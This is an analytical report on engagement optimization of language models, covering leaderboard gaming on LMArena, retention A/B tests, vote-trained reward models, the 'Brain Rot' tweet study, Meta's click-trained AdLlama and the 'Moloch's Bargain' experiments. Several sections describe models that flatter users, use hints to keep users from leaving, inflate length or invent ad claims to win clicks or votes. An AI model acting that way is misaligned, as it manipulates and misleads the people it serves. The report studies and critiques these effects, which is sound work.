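If a developer tests 27 identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200, the highest score will be about 1222 on average, purely by chance. This assumes that each score has a standard error of about 11 points, based on the margin of error of about 21 points for each of Cohere's two copies. The highest of 27 independent scores is, on average, two standard errors above the true score. With two copies, the highest score would average about 1206, and with fifty, about 1225.

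Real variants do differ. Let s be the standard error and t the standard deviation of the variants' true scores. If both follow a bell curve, the winner of 27 has a measured lead over the average variant of about 2√(s² + t²). The real share of that lead is t²/(s² + t²), and the rest is luck. With s = 11:

| True spread between variants (t) | Winner's measured score | Winner's true score | Inflation |
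|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1222 | 1200 | 22 |
| 20 | 1246 | 1235 | 11 |
| 40 | 1283 | 1277 | 6 |

As the variants become more different, luck accounts for less of the winner's lead. But the developer's total advantage over a rival who tests only one model grows, because the winner really is better at getting votes. New votes after release will remove the inflation in the last column, but not the rest of the advantage.

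LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that the inflation is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. A simple calculation gives a roughly similar figure. If each variant gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high.

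LMArena also objected to a simulation by Singh and colleagues. The paper reports the result as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how much the variants differ, an amount the researchers had assumed. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. That's true, and a 17-point gap means winning 52% of the time instead of 50%, but people who quote a leaderboard usually quote the rank.

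Leaderboard scores can be inflated even without private testing. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) shows that, among equally good models, scores near the top of any leaderboard tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low.

LMArena denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer can test as many variants as the site has room for. But since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has labelled the score of any model tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. The site's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants privately.

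### Llama 4 and the correction for style

LMArena's main defence was that it is good to help developers find the model people prefer, but whether that is true depends on what wins votes. In April 2025, Meta launched its Llama 4 models and advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick. In the launch announcement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version".

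The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on LMArena was different from the one people could download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), LMArena complained that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. AINews' *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reported that the released version then ranked well behind the leading models. However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name.

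The episode is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to win votes, but it doesn't show how Meta did so. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of the 27 private variants. Meta may have picked the experimental version by its votes, trained it to win votes, or both.

By then LMArena already had a correction for style. Li and colleagues had added terms for the differences in length and formatting between the two answers, so that the regression could estimate how much each feature helps to win votes. With length alone, the formula is:

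log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

a and b are the models' scores after the correction, and γ is the advantage from length. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) matter a lot in a short answer but hardly at all in a long one. Length mattered much more than headings, bold text or lists. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

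Arena later extended the correction to emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Correcting for this lowered the rank of the experimental Llama 4 model.

Removing the effect of length could penalize models for being helpful, because long answers may win partly by containing more useful information. The correction also covers only the features somebody thought to include, so a model that wins votes by agreeing with the voter would keep its full advantage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data are observational and propose randomized trials to separate length from quality.

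Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a ranking of AI agents, launched in June 2026, that counts signals such as file downloads, retries and signs of disapproval instead of relying on votes alone. Getting someone to download a bad file should be harder than winning a vote with a cheerful tone. But these signals are still user reactions, and developers can select for them too.

### Do routine A/B tests select for models that keep users?

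Companies that run chatbots constantly change their models and prompts, and they often use A/B tests to decide which changes to keep. If they judge changes by whether users come back, they will keep the ones that raise retention, whatever those changes were meant to do. Some critics therefore argue that chatbots will gradually become better at keeping users, even if no developer tries to make them clingy or flattering.

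A simple calculation shows how much this kind of selection could raise retention. Suppose a company tests 50 updates in a year and keeps every one that gets a positive result. The updates' true effects on retention average zero, with a standard deviation of 1%. If 10% of users normally return and each test group has a million people, the standard error of the measured effect is about 0.4%. The company keeps about half the updates, and these raise retention by an average of 0.74% each. If the effects compound, retention is about 20% higher by the end of the year. With 10,000 people per group, as in Chai's tests, noise hides most of the effects and the gain is only about 5%.

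So the gains from routine testing can add up, especially for a company with many users. But the calculation doesn't show what kind of change produces them. Better answers also raise retention. As in Shapira and colleagues' result on sycophancy, selection makes a model clingier only if clingier updates tend to score higher than the others.

The evidence is mixed on whether selecting for retention favours replies that satisfy users. At Chai, choosing replies that users wouldn't want to replace improved retention more than choosing replies that kept them talking, which suggests that satisfaction matters. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional companion and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm, and 43 after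 it hinted that it had one more thing to say. Selecting for retention would therefore probably remove the arm-grabbing but keep the hints. However, participants stated these intentions after reading a single message, and people might tire of the hints after a month.

A/B tests are also an imprecise way to shape a model, because a company uses each one to accept or reject a whole update. Chai's reward model, by contrast, chose among four replies every time a user sent a message. If an update makes a model clingy, a company could easily reject it for other reasons, or combine it with an improvement that hides its effect.

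Companies clearly use such tests. Chai used them to compare reward models, and OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in A/B tests before the company withdrew it. It's less clear how much weight large developers give to retention when it conflicts with other measures.

A developer could test the argument by running the updates it kept and the ones it rejected on the same prompts, then comparing how often each set flatters users or tries to keep them talking after they say goodbye. If the kept updates did so no more often than the rejected ones, the developer's A/B tests probably weren't pushing the model toward that behaviour.

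## Popular posts as training data

Votes can affect a language model before it has any users. Most of its training text comes from the web, and developers sometimes use the votes on posts to choose that text or to train a reward model. The language model may then produce more of the kind of writing that gets upvotes on Reddit, even if nobody meant to make the model engaging.

### Reddit score as a filter

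OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose training data for GPT-2 in 2019. It wanted web pages that people had found worth reading, but checking pages by hand would have cost too much. So it collected pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, which gave about 8 million documents.

OpenAI used votes to filter the web pages in GPT-2's training data. The vote threshold was low, so the filter probably did more to remove spam than to favour viral pages. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a model trained on unfiltered pages, so it's hard to say how much the votes affected GPT-2's writing.

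### From upvotes to preference pairs

Forums can supply millions of the comparisons that reward models train on. The question serves as the prompt, and of any two replies, the one with more votes counts as the winner. Anthropic researchers used this method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), making 5.8 million training pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. They scored each Stack Exchange answer as follows:

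score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked accepted the answer

Answers with 6 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so small differences in votes often don't affect the score. An accepted answer with 3 upvotes also scores 3.

Votes also depend on when somebody posted. A comment written in the first hour has longer to collect upvotes than one written the next day. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities, tries to correct for this. According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a comment is labelled as preferred only if it has more votes than the other and hasn't been visible for longer. If a 9 a.m. comment has 100 upvotes and a noon comment has 60, the dataset leaves the pair out. If the noon comment has 120, it is labelled as preferred. *When Weak LLMs Speak with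 Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still used this dataset.

Under this rule, the first comment in a thread can only appear as a loser. If quick comments tend to differ from later ones, for example by being shorter, a reward model could learn to penalize that difference. Timestamps also can't correct for luck, because a late comment can benefit from a chance first upvote, just as comments in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment benefited from fake ones.

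The largest of these efforts, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained reward models on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. Each answer's score was its upvotes minus its downvotes, with acceptance counted as one extra upvote. The paper describes no correction for posting time. Pairs whose scores differed by one or two votes were about as useful for training as pairs that differed by more than ten.

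The choice of site mattered much more. The team trained a separate reward model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and checked how often its preferences matched visitors' votes on LMArena. The Stack Exchange model matched 62.8% of the time, the Quora model 60.2% and the Reddit model only 55.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. So Reddit upvotes are a poor guide to which chatbot answer people prefer. Tastes may also vary within Reddit, and *PrefPalette* (2025) collected 10,000 pairs from each of 680 communities to model them separately.

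Reward models trained on votes also tend to overrate length. Early in training, the Stack Exchange model picked the winning answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. The second figure improved slowly with more data. Wang and colleagues then used their vote-trained model as the starting point for a reward model in Alibaba's training pipeline, and measured gains of 4% to 8% on internal tests. So Stack Exchange voters may well have had some influence on commercial chatbots.

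In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of writing gets upvotes, using 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They ranked each answer only against others to the same question, because raw counts depend heavily on how many people saw the question. Higher-ranked answers tended to be more emotional and more vividly written, and explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with rank. When the researchers asked language models to write answers that would get more engagement, the models instead added more evidence and step-by-step explanation.

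A reward model trained on these votes might therefore push a chatbot toward more feeling and less argument. The data are observational, though, and ranking answers within a question doesn't remove the head start that early ones get.

### The "Brain Rot" experiment

Popular posts might also change a model that trains on their text without a reward model. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, tested this on four small open models: Llama 3 8B and three Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They further trained the finished chat models to predict the text of Twitter posts.

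The researchers defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, a junk post had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and at most 500 of these reactions. Under the second, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by content. It labelled clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasts about lifestyle as junk, and accurate, thoughtful posts as controls. Its labels matched human labels for 76% of a sample of posts.

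Each set contained 1.22 million tokens, and the researchers trained each model on its set three times. They then trained every model, including a baseline that had skipped the first step, on the same 5,000 sample requests and answers, which is called instruction tuning. The models therefore differed only in which tweets, if any, they had been trained on.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B under the first definition. The science test consists of grade-school questions that the model answers step by step, and the long-text test requires it to find and combine facts in a long document. The risk score is GPT-4o's rating of the model's replies to harmful requests, and a higher score is worse. The psychopathy score comes from multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations.

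| Share of junk | Science questions | Long texts | Risk score | Psychopathy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 |

The scores in the first two columns get steadily worse as the share of junk rises, which is good evidence that the choice of tweets caused the decline. The exact figures are less reliable, because the paper gives a second set of results for the same mixtures, and the two sets differ by up to 6 points on long texts. On the science questions, the score for the mixture with no junk is 74.9 in the second set instead of 72.1.

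Junk defined by content did less harm. Llama 3 scored 67.7 on the science questions after training on only this junk and 76.6 after training on the matching controls. Replacing a fifth of the junk with good posts eliminated the loss.

Llama 3 was also the most fragile of the four models. Training on short, popular tweets lowered its score on the science questions by 15 points compared with the control tweets, but lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 4 to 7. The psychopathy result depends even more on Llama 3. Its psychopathy score jumped to about 40 after training on the control tweets alone, while for the Qwen models junk raised the score by at most 8 points over the controls. Qwen3 4B ended up with a far lower score than it had before training.

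A much larger model, Llama 3 70B, saw its score on the science questions fall from 57.8 to 52.7 when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers report no control run for this model, so some of the drop could come from training on tweets of any kind.

After Llama 3 was trained on short, popular tweets, 75% of its mistakes on the science questions came from answering without reasoning first. Tweets rarely include reasoning steps, so the model may just have been imitating them.

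### Was it popularity or length?

The first definition of junk combines a tweet's length and popularity, so Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on tweets chosen by length alone and by popularity alone. As further controls, they used random tweets and ordinary web pages from C4, a public dataset.

| Further training text | Science questions | Long texts | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
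| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Long tweets | 75.2 | 90.1 | 61.2 |
| Short tweets | 65.2 | 73.2 | 89.8 |
| Tweets with no reactions | 70.7 | 83.9 | 64.8 |
| Popular tweets | 54.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Short and popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Popularity mattered more than length on the science questions. Models trained on popular tweets scored 17 points lower than those trained on tweets with no reactions, and models trained on short tweets scored 10 points lower than those trained on long ones. Length mattered somewhat more than popularity on long texts and much more for risk, where popular tweets produced a lower score than random tweets. Training on popular tweets therefore seems to harm reasoning, but there is little sign here that it makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests.

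On the long-text and risk measures, random tweets did more than three-quarters as much damage as short, popular tweets. Ordinary web pages lowered the science score as much as random tweets did. A large part of the "brain rot" therefore comes from training a finished chatbot on raw text, or on tweets of any kind, and popularity adds to it.

It isn't clear why popular tweets are worse for reasoning. Xing and colleagues point out that a badly written post can become popular because a famous account posted it. Popular tweets may also cover different topics, and the experiment didn't control for topic. The short, popular tweets were angrier and more negative than the controls, but their vocabulary was similarly varied and they included fewer duplicates, so repetition is an unlikely explanation.

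The study also didn't measure whether the models became more engaging. A model trained on popular tweets might write posts that get more likes, or it might only copy the tweets' brevity and tone.

### Attempts to repair the models

Xing and colleagues first tried to fix the damaged Llama 3 model without more training, by giving it criticism of its reasoning and asking for a new answer. The model made even more mistakes when it wrote the criticism itself. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the baseline. But GPT-4o-mini also corrected facts and logic, which may explain much of the improvement.

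They then increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which contained almost five times as many tokens as the junk. At best, the gap to the baseline shrank from 20 points to 17 on the science questions, from 23 to 9 on long texts, and from 27 to 17 on risk. Training on the control tweets, or on up to 2.4 million tokens of web pages, helped less.

The paper's conclusion that the damage is deeply internalized seems too strong. The web pages came from C4, which had cut the undamaged model's science score by 11 points, so they were a poor choice for repairing the damage. The instruction examples came from Alpaca, a 2023 dataset of answers generated by an older OpenAI model. Meta used far more data and effort to turn Llama 3 into a chatbot, and repeating that work might repair much more.

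Another experiment suggests that later training can remove at least some such effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how much text about AI systems a model read in its earlier training and measured the model's narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, removed most of the effect on these traits. The texts were not tweets, and the study didn't start from a finished chatbot, so it doesn't directly contradict Xing and colleagues.

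### How much popular text do real models train on?

Developers are unlikely to end a chatbot's training with nothing but viral tweets. The experiment used very little text, less than a millionth of the roughly 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3. That text had such a large effect because it came last and wasn't mixed with anything else. The effect shrank when Xing and colleagues made each update to the weights ten times smaller, and the model trained only on junk scored 87.6 on long texts instead of 71.

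Viral posts are also rare. About half of the tweets in the researchers' collection were short, but only 2.8% had more than 500 reactions. A developer who added a plain scrape of Twitter to a model's training data would therefore get something like the random tweets in the table. Keeping only the tweets with the most likes, much as OpenAI kept web pages with enough Reddit karma, would produce something like the popular ones.

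Companies rarely publish their training mixtures, so Xing and colleagues looked at the Pile, a public dataset from 2020, and calculated that about 17% of it is social or user-generated text. The figure is a poor guide to the share of tweets in training data, because the Pile has no Twitter section. Most of the 17% seems to be answers from Stack Exchange and web pages chosen by Reddit score, as GPT-2's training pages were. Xing and colleagues are concerned with developers who update an existing model on newly collected text, where one source can make up a much larger share. They don't claim that their own mixtures resemble a full training run.

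The result can be quite different when a model trains from the start on bad text mixed with plenty of other text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch with different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. A moderate amount improved general knowledge scores, and versions trained on more 4chan text recognized toxic language better. According to The Decoder, the least toxic version was trained on about 10% 4chan data and used a method that suppressed toxic output as it wrote, while versions with larger shares became more toxic and harder to correct. The comparison with popular posts is only rough, because the 4chan text was toxic rather than popular.

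As of December 2026, no other team seems to have published a replication or detailed critique of the "Brain Rot" study. The most useful checks are the extra controls in the paper's own October 2026 version. They support a narrower claim than the paper's title: brief training on tweets makes small chat models worse, and popular tweets are especially bad for their reasoning.

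## Meta's AdLlama: a model trained on Facebook clicks

Ads give cleaner data about the effect of wording than popular tweets do, because advertisers often run several texts with the same picture for the same audience. Meta used such comparisons to train AdLlama, a language model that rewrites Facebook ads, and tested it with real advertisers in early 2024.

*Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements* (2021) describes a similar, earlier system that Microsoft used in Bing. That system learned from ordinary text, human-written ads and user clicks. Meta's researchers call their method reinforcement learning with performance feedback. It replaces annotators' ratings with the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times an ad was shown (its impressions).

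AdLlama worked inside Text Generation, a feature of Meta's software for buying ads. The advertiser writes the ad text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses which to run.

### From clicks to a reward model

The training data came from an older feature, Multiple Text Options, which let advertisers enter several versions of a text by hand. Meta's system showed these versions to users and identified which performed best. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions, and paired versions of the same ad that differed only in the main text. This produced about 7 million pairs. In each pair, the version with the higher click-through rate counted as the winner.

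A reward model learned from the pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula, as if each pair were a vote between two answers. It correctly predicted the winner in about 57% of pairs that weren't in its training data, compared with 50% for guessing.

The labels are noisy too, so even a perfect judge of ads would often seem to be wrong. Suppose one text has a true click-through rate of 3.0% and the other 3.3%. If each has 2,000 impressions, the better text will get the higher measured rate only about 71% of the time. Random errors like these partly cancel out over millions of pairs, but systematic errors, such as a bias toward long texts, don't.

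The difference in clicks within a pair may also partly reflect who saw each ad. The researchers attribute it to the text because everything else about the two ads was identical. But Multiple Text Options optimized which version to show as well as testing them. If it showed one text more often to people who click on a lot of ads, that text would do better partly because of its readers. Assigning texts to users at random would rule this out.

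### Two penalties

Reinforcement learning then tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, using about 5.5 million human-written ad texts as prompts. The training goal was:

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model − α × length

The first penalty is the usual one for moving away from the starting model. The second subtracts α for every token in the text. The researchers added it because the model tended to write longer ads. They don't explain why it did, but reward models trained on Stack Exchange votes also overrated length, and adding another selling point may be an easy way to raise an ad's predicted clicks.

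With α = 0.002, for example, a text with 50 extra tokens loses 0.1 points, so it scores higher than the shorter text only if the reward model predicts a more than 52.5% chance that it will win. Like LMArena's style correction, the length penalty addresses only a bias that somebody noticed.

Even with both penalties, training for too long made the ads repetitive or irrelevant, while their predicted score kept rising. So the researchers picked a version from partway through training, using a small number of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data. Clicks were therefore not the only influence on AdLlama. People looking at sample texts would easily notice repetition but might miss a plausible false claim.

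### The A/B test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers one of two versions of the tool. Of these, 17,217 got AdLlama and 17,632 got the previous model, Imitation LLM v2. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations in total.

The previous model was also a fine-tuned language model, but it had learned by imitating rewritten ads. Some of the rewrites came from people and others from a larger Llama 2 model, following instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question".

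| Outcome | Previous model | AdLlama | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate, adjusted | 3.1% | 3.3% | +6.7% |
| Click-through rate, raw | 3.04% | 3.44% | +13% |
| Ad variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% |

The number of ads stayed about the same, so advertisers ran more versions of each ad. Total clicks per advertiser rose, but impressions did not clearly change.

The adjusted click-through rate controls for each advertiser's earlier click-through rate, budget, industry and several other characteristics, which roughly halves the estimated effect. The two groups looked alike on average, but a few huge advertisers account for a large share of impressions, and AdLlama's group may have received a slightly better set of them by chance. Meta used the smaller figure as its headline result.

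The 6.7% increase has a p-value of 0.0296, which means that if the two models were equally good at attracting clicks, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 3% of the time. The paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so AdLlama probably did increase clicks, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. All the researchers were current or former Meta employees, and companies have more reason to publish successes than failures, so the true effect may well be smaller than 6.7%.

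The random assignment is good evidence that switching models caused the increase. It's weaker evidence that the click data did, because the two models also differed in their other training data and in the training method. Han and colleagues' experiment with hearts didn't have this problem. For AdLlama, a good control would be a third model trained the same way but with the winners and losers shuffled.

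Both groups also had an AI tool, so the test doesn't show how AdLlama compares with people writing all their own ads.

### What Meta didn't measure

Meta measured clicks, impressions, and the number of ads and variations. It didn't measure purchases, complaints or the accuracy of the texts.

The lack of purchase data matters because the paper describes the extra clicks as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. Suppose an ad is shown 100,000 times. With the old model, it gets 3,100 clicks, and 5% of those people buy, which makes 155 sales. With AdLlama, it gets 3,300 clicks, but if the extra 200 people are only curious, sales stay at 155. An advertiser who pays a fixed price per click would then pay about 6% more for each sale. Sales rise only if more than 4.7% of the 3,300 people who click buy something.

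A change to Meta's ads can affect clicks and purchases by different amounts. *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta credited improvements to its ad ranking in the second quarter of 2026 with 8.3% more clicks and 15.7% more conversions (purchases or other actions that an advertiser wants). AdLlama's effect on sales could therefore also be larger than its effect on clicks. Meta has tested the effect on conversions for at least one other AI tool, its video generator. Advertisers who used it had 3% higher conversion rates than those who didn't, according to *Meta Q1 2026 $56.3B revenue as AI tools double advertiser adoption* (PPC Land, 2026).

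A bigger gap is that the training goal doesn't directly check whether ads are accurate. The reward model learned from ads written by people, who presumably mostly offered free shipping when they wrote "free shipping". If those words attracted clicks, the reward model would give a high score to any ad containing them, including one for a shop that charges for delivery. The only part of the training goal that discourages this is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In simulated sales pitches, models trained to win over an audience misrepresented products more often.

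Meta's researchers knew that ad-writing models make things up, because they mention higher hallucination rates in the machine-written examples used for the previous model. Yet when they discuss what else to optimize, they cover creativity, following the advertiser's instructions and the variety of ads on the platform, but not truthfulness. Comparing the two models' truthfulness would be fairly easy. Raters could read both models' variations of the same original ads, without knowing which model wrote which, and count the claims the advertiser never made.

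### Two more filters on the text

AdLlama's text could run only if an advertiser selected it, so the test measured clicks on the suggestions advertisers chose, along with whatever else they ran. Advertisers' choices could remove many false claims, since they know their own products and may get into trouble for lying about them. Their choices could also make false claims more common. Suppose 5% of suggestions are exaggerated and advertisers use 20% of the honest ones. If they use only 10% of the exaggerated ones, the exaggerated share falls to 2.6% of the suggestions that run. If they like exaggeration and use 30%, the share rises to 7.3%.

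The researchers think advertisers used more variations because they were more satisfied with AdLlama's suggestions. They also propose training later versions on clicks weighted by the chance that an advertiser will select the text. Such a model would learn to appeal to advertisers as well as to Facebook users, so the advertisers' choices would be a less independent check on it.

Advertisers don't always get to check AI-generated ads before they run, either. In June 2026 the outdoor retailer REI found that Meta had enrolled it in an AI image tool without its consent, and that an ad with a distorted bicycle had run on Instagram for about a week, according to PPC Land's *Meta ad spend returns $4.13 per dollar* (2026). That was a different tool, but the same could happen with ad text if a platform switched on rewriting by default.

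Meta's ad system can then act as a third filter by favouring whichever variation performs best. AdLlama's advertisers gave the system more texts to choose from, which might explain some of AdLlama's gain, but probably not much. If texts for the same ad typically differ by 10% in click-through rate, and the system always finds the best one, going from four texts to five raises the click-through rate by only a little over 1%.

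### Alibaba's click-trained product titles

Researchers at Alibaba trained a similar model to write product titles for ads on a large shopping platform. Unlike Meta, they compared the model's titles with titles written by people (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*).

The researchers generated five titles for each of 200,000 products, each imitating the style of a different successful ad. For two weeks, the platform showed users these titles and the existing human-written ones. The researchers paired each AI title that got a higher click-through rate than the product's human-written title with that title, which gave them 500,000 training pairs. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model from such pairs without a separate reward model.

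Noise was a serious problem because most products got few views. In an early attempt with 50,000 pairs, the trained model beat the human title for only 42.1% of products. Accuracy at picking winners was 52.3% for models trained on products with up to 100 views and 57.6% for models trained on products with more than 500. This supports the idea that noisy clicks partly explain the 57% accuracy of AdLlama's reward model.

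Chen and colleagues addressed this by running the whole test on two separate groups of users at once. A pair got full weight only if the AI title won in both groups, and half weight otherwise. Bigger leads also earned more weight. For example, if two AI titles for the same product beat the human one by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points, and only the first won in both groups, the first would get four times the weight of the second. Even so, a title no better than the human one will win in both groups about a quarter of the time.

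They then tested five methods on a million new products, with one AI title per product competing against the human one.

| Method | Products where the AI title won | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no click training | 41.0% | −9.8% |
| Imitating one successful ad | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Fine-tuning on each product's best title | 52.3% | +0.9% |
| DPO with equal weights | 56.0% | +3.5% |
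| DPO with weighted pairs | 60.2% | +4.8% |

All five methods used the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5. The methods that trained on clicks did better than those that didn't, and giving more weight to reliable clicks helped further. This is better evidence than Meta's that the click feedback itself caused the improvement, though Chen and colleagues don't give margins of error.

After full deployment, the gain over human titles was much smaller, at 1.11%. The paper doesn't explain why. Revenue per thousand impressions rose by 1.02%, but people didn't necessarily buy more. If advertisers pay for each click, the platform's revenue rises almost automatically with clicks.

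Alibaba prompted the model not to invent prices, promotions, shipping terms or endorsements, but the researchers didn't measure how well it complied. Many of the published examples look harmless, such as moving "304 Stainless Steel Interior" to the front of a title for a cooking pot. Others are more doubtful. The human title for a heated knee massager described what the product does, but the click-trained model's title began with "Finally Found an Efficient Heated Knee Wrap!", which sounds like a recommendation from a happy customer even though no customer wrote it.

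### Later versions of Meta's tool

Meta has published much less about what came after AdLlama. *Improving Meta Generative Ad Text using Reinforcement Learning* (Nikulkov, 2025), presented at a software conference in November 2025, covered the method and its use on Facebook, but the abstract includes no new results.

According to Meta's developer documentation, Text Generation draws on the advertiser's original text, previous ads and business page. In June 2026 Meta announced an enhanced version that would also write the words inside images and use past ad performance to suggest different messages, as PPC Land reported. It was also testing a tool that identifies an advertiser's successful ads, generates new ones based on them and tests those. Meta described this as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*).

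If the tool puts past results in the model's prompt, the model could adapt to them in context, adding to the effect of any earlier training on clicks. Meta doesn't seem to have said whether its current text model still trains on clicks or now trains on purchases instead.

Use of Meta's AI ad tools has also grown a lot. By July 2026, more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of them, according to PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains* (2026), though not all used them for text.

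AdLlama had only one round of training, on ads that people had written. Its developers suggested feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training so the model could discover new kinds of ad and keep up with trends. If exaggerated ads get slightly more clicks, they could then make up a larger share each round, as false posts did in the earlier worked example, unless advertisers reject them or Meta starts measuring accuracy.

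## Moloch's Bargain: models trained to win over a simulated audience

Meta trained AdLlama on clicks from real people but didn't measure whether its ads were accurate. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) checked for misleading content in text written for a simulated audience, with a language model playing the shoppers, voters and social media users. Small models trained to win over this audience got more votes and, in most cases, also produced more misleading or inflammatory text. El and Zou concluded that competition between AI systems could become a race to the bottom.

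The name comes from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, as Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* explains. Alexander used Moloch, a biblical god associated with child sacrifice, as a name for competition that leaves everybody worse off even though nobody wants that outcome.

### Three contests and an audience of film characters

In the sales task, a model read the description of an electronic product on Amazon and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the election task, it turned the biography of a US congressional candidate into a short campaign speech. In the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article from CNN or the *Daily Mail*. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts included an instruction to stay faithful to the source, but the social media prompt also included an instruction to write a post that would get the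 most likes.

El and Zou trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote some reasoning before each message, but the audience saw only the message.

GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 personas taken from a dataset of film characters. The published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter, washed-up actor from the comedy *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona read two messages about the same source, wrote down some thoughts, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like, with no option to reject both.

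### Training on votes and on comments

The simplest training method in the study is rejection fine-tuning. The model writes two messages, the audience votes, and the model trains on the winner along with the reasoning that led to it. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

loss = −log P(winning message | source)

P is the probability that the model gives to the winning text after reading the source, so reducing the loss makes texts like the winners more probable. The loss doesn't use the losing message. El and Zou ran this training once, so their experiment resembles a single round of the earlier worked example with 2% false posts.

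A vote doesn't reveal what the audience liked about a message. A shopper might like the list of colours in a pitch but find the opening dull. El and Zou therefore also tried a method they call text feedback, which trains the model to predict what each of the 20 personas wrote about the two messages:

loss = −log P(winning message | source) − λ × [sum over the 20 personas of log P(persona's comments | source, both messages)]

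El and Zou set λ, the weight given to the comments, to 1. Because each winning message comes with 20 sets of comments, much of what the model learns to write is text that GPT-4o mini wrote in the voice of film characters.

### What the training changed

The trained models competed against their untrained versions on the test sources. The table shows how often they won.

| Task | Model | Win rate after rejection fine-tuning | Win rate after text feedback |
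|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% |

The abstract describes the 57.5% in the table as a "7.5% engagement boost". Personas who had to like one of two posts chose the trained model's post 57.5% of the time, 7.5 percentage points above an even split. This doesn't mean the posts would get 7.5% more likes on a real platform, where people can scroll past both. The "6.3% increase in sales" and "4.9% gain in vote share" are also percentage points above 50%.

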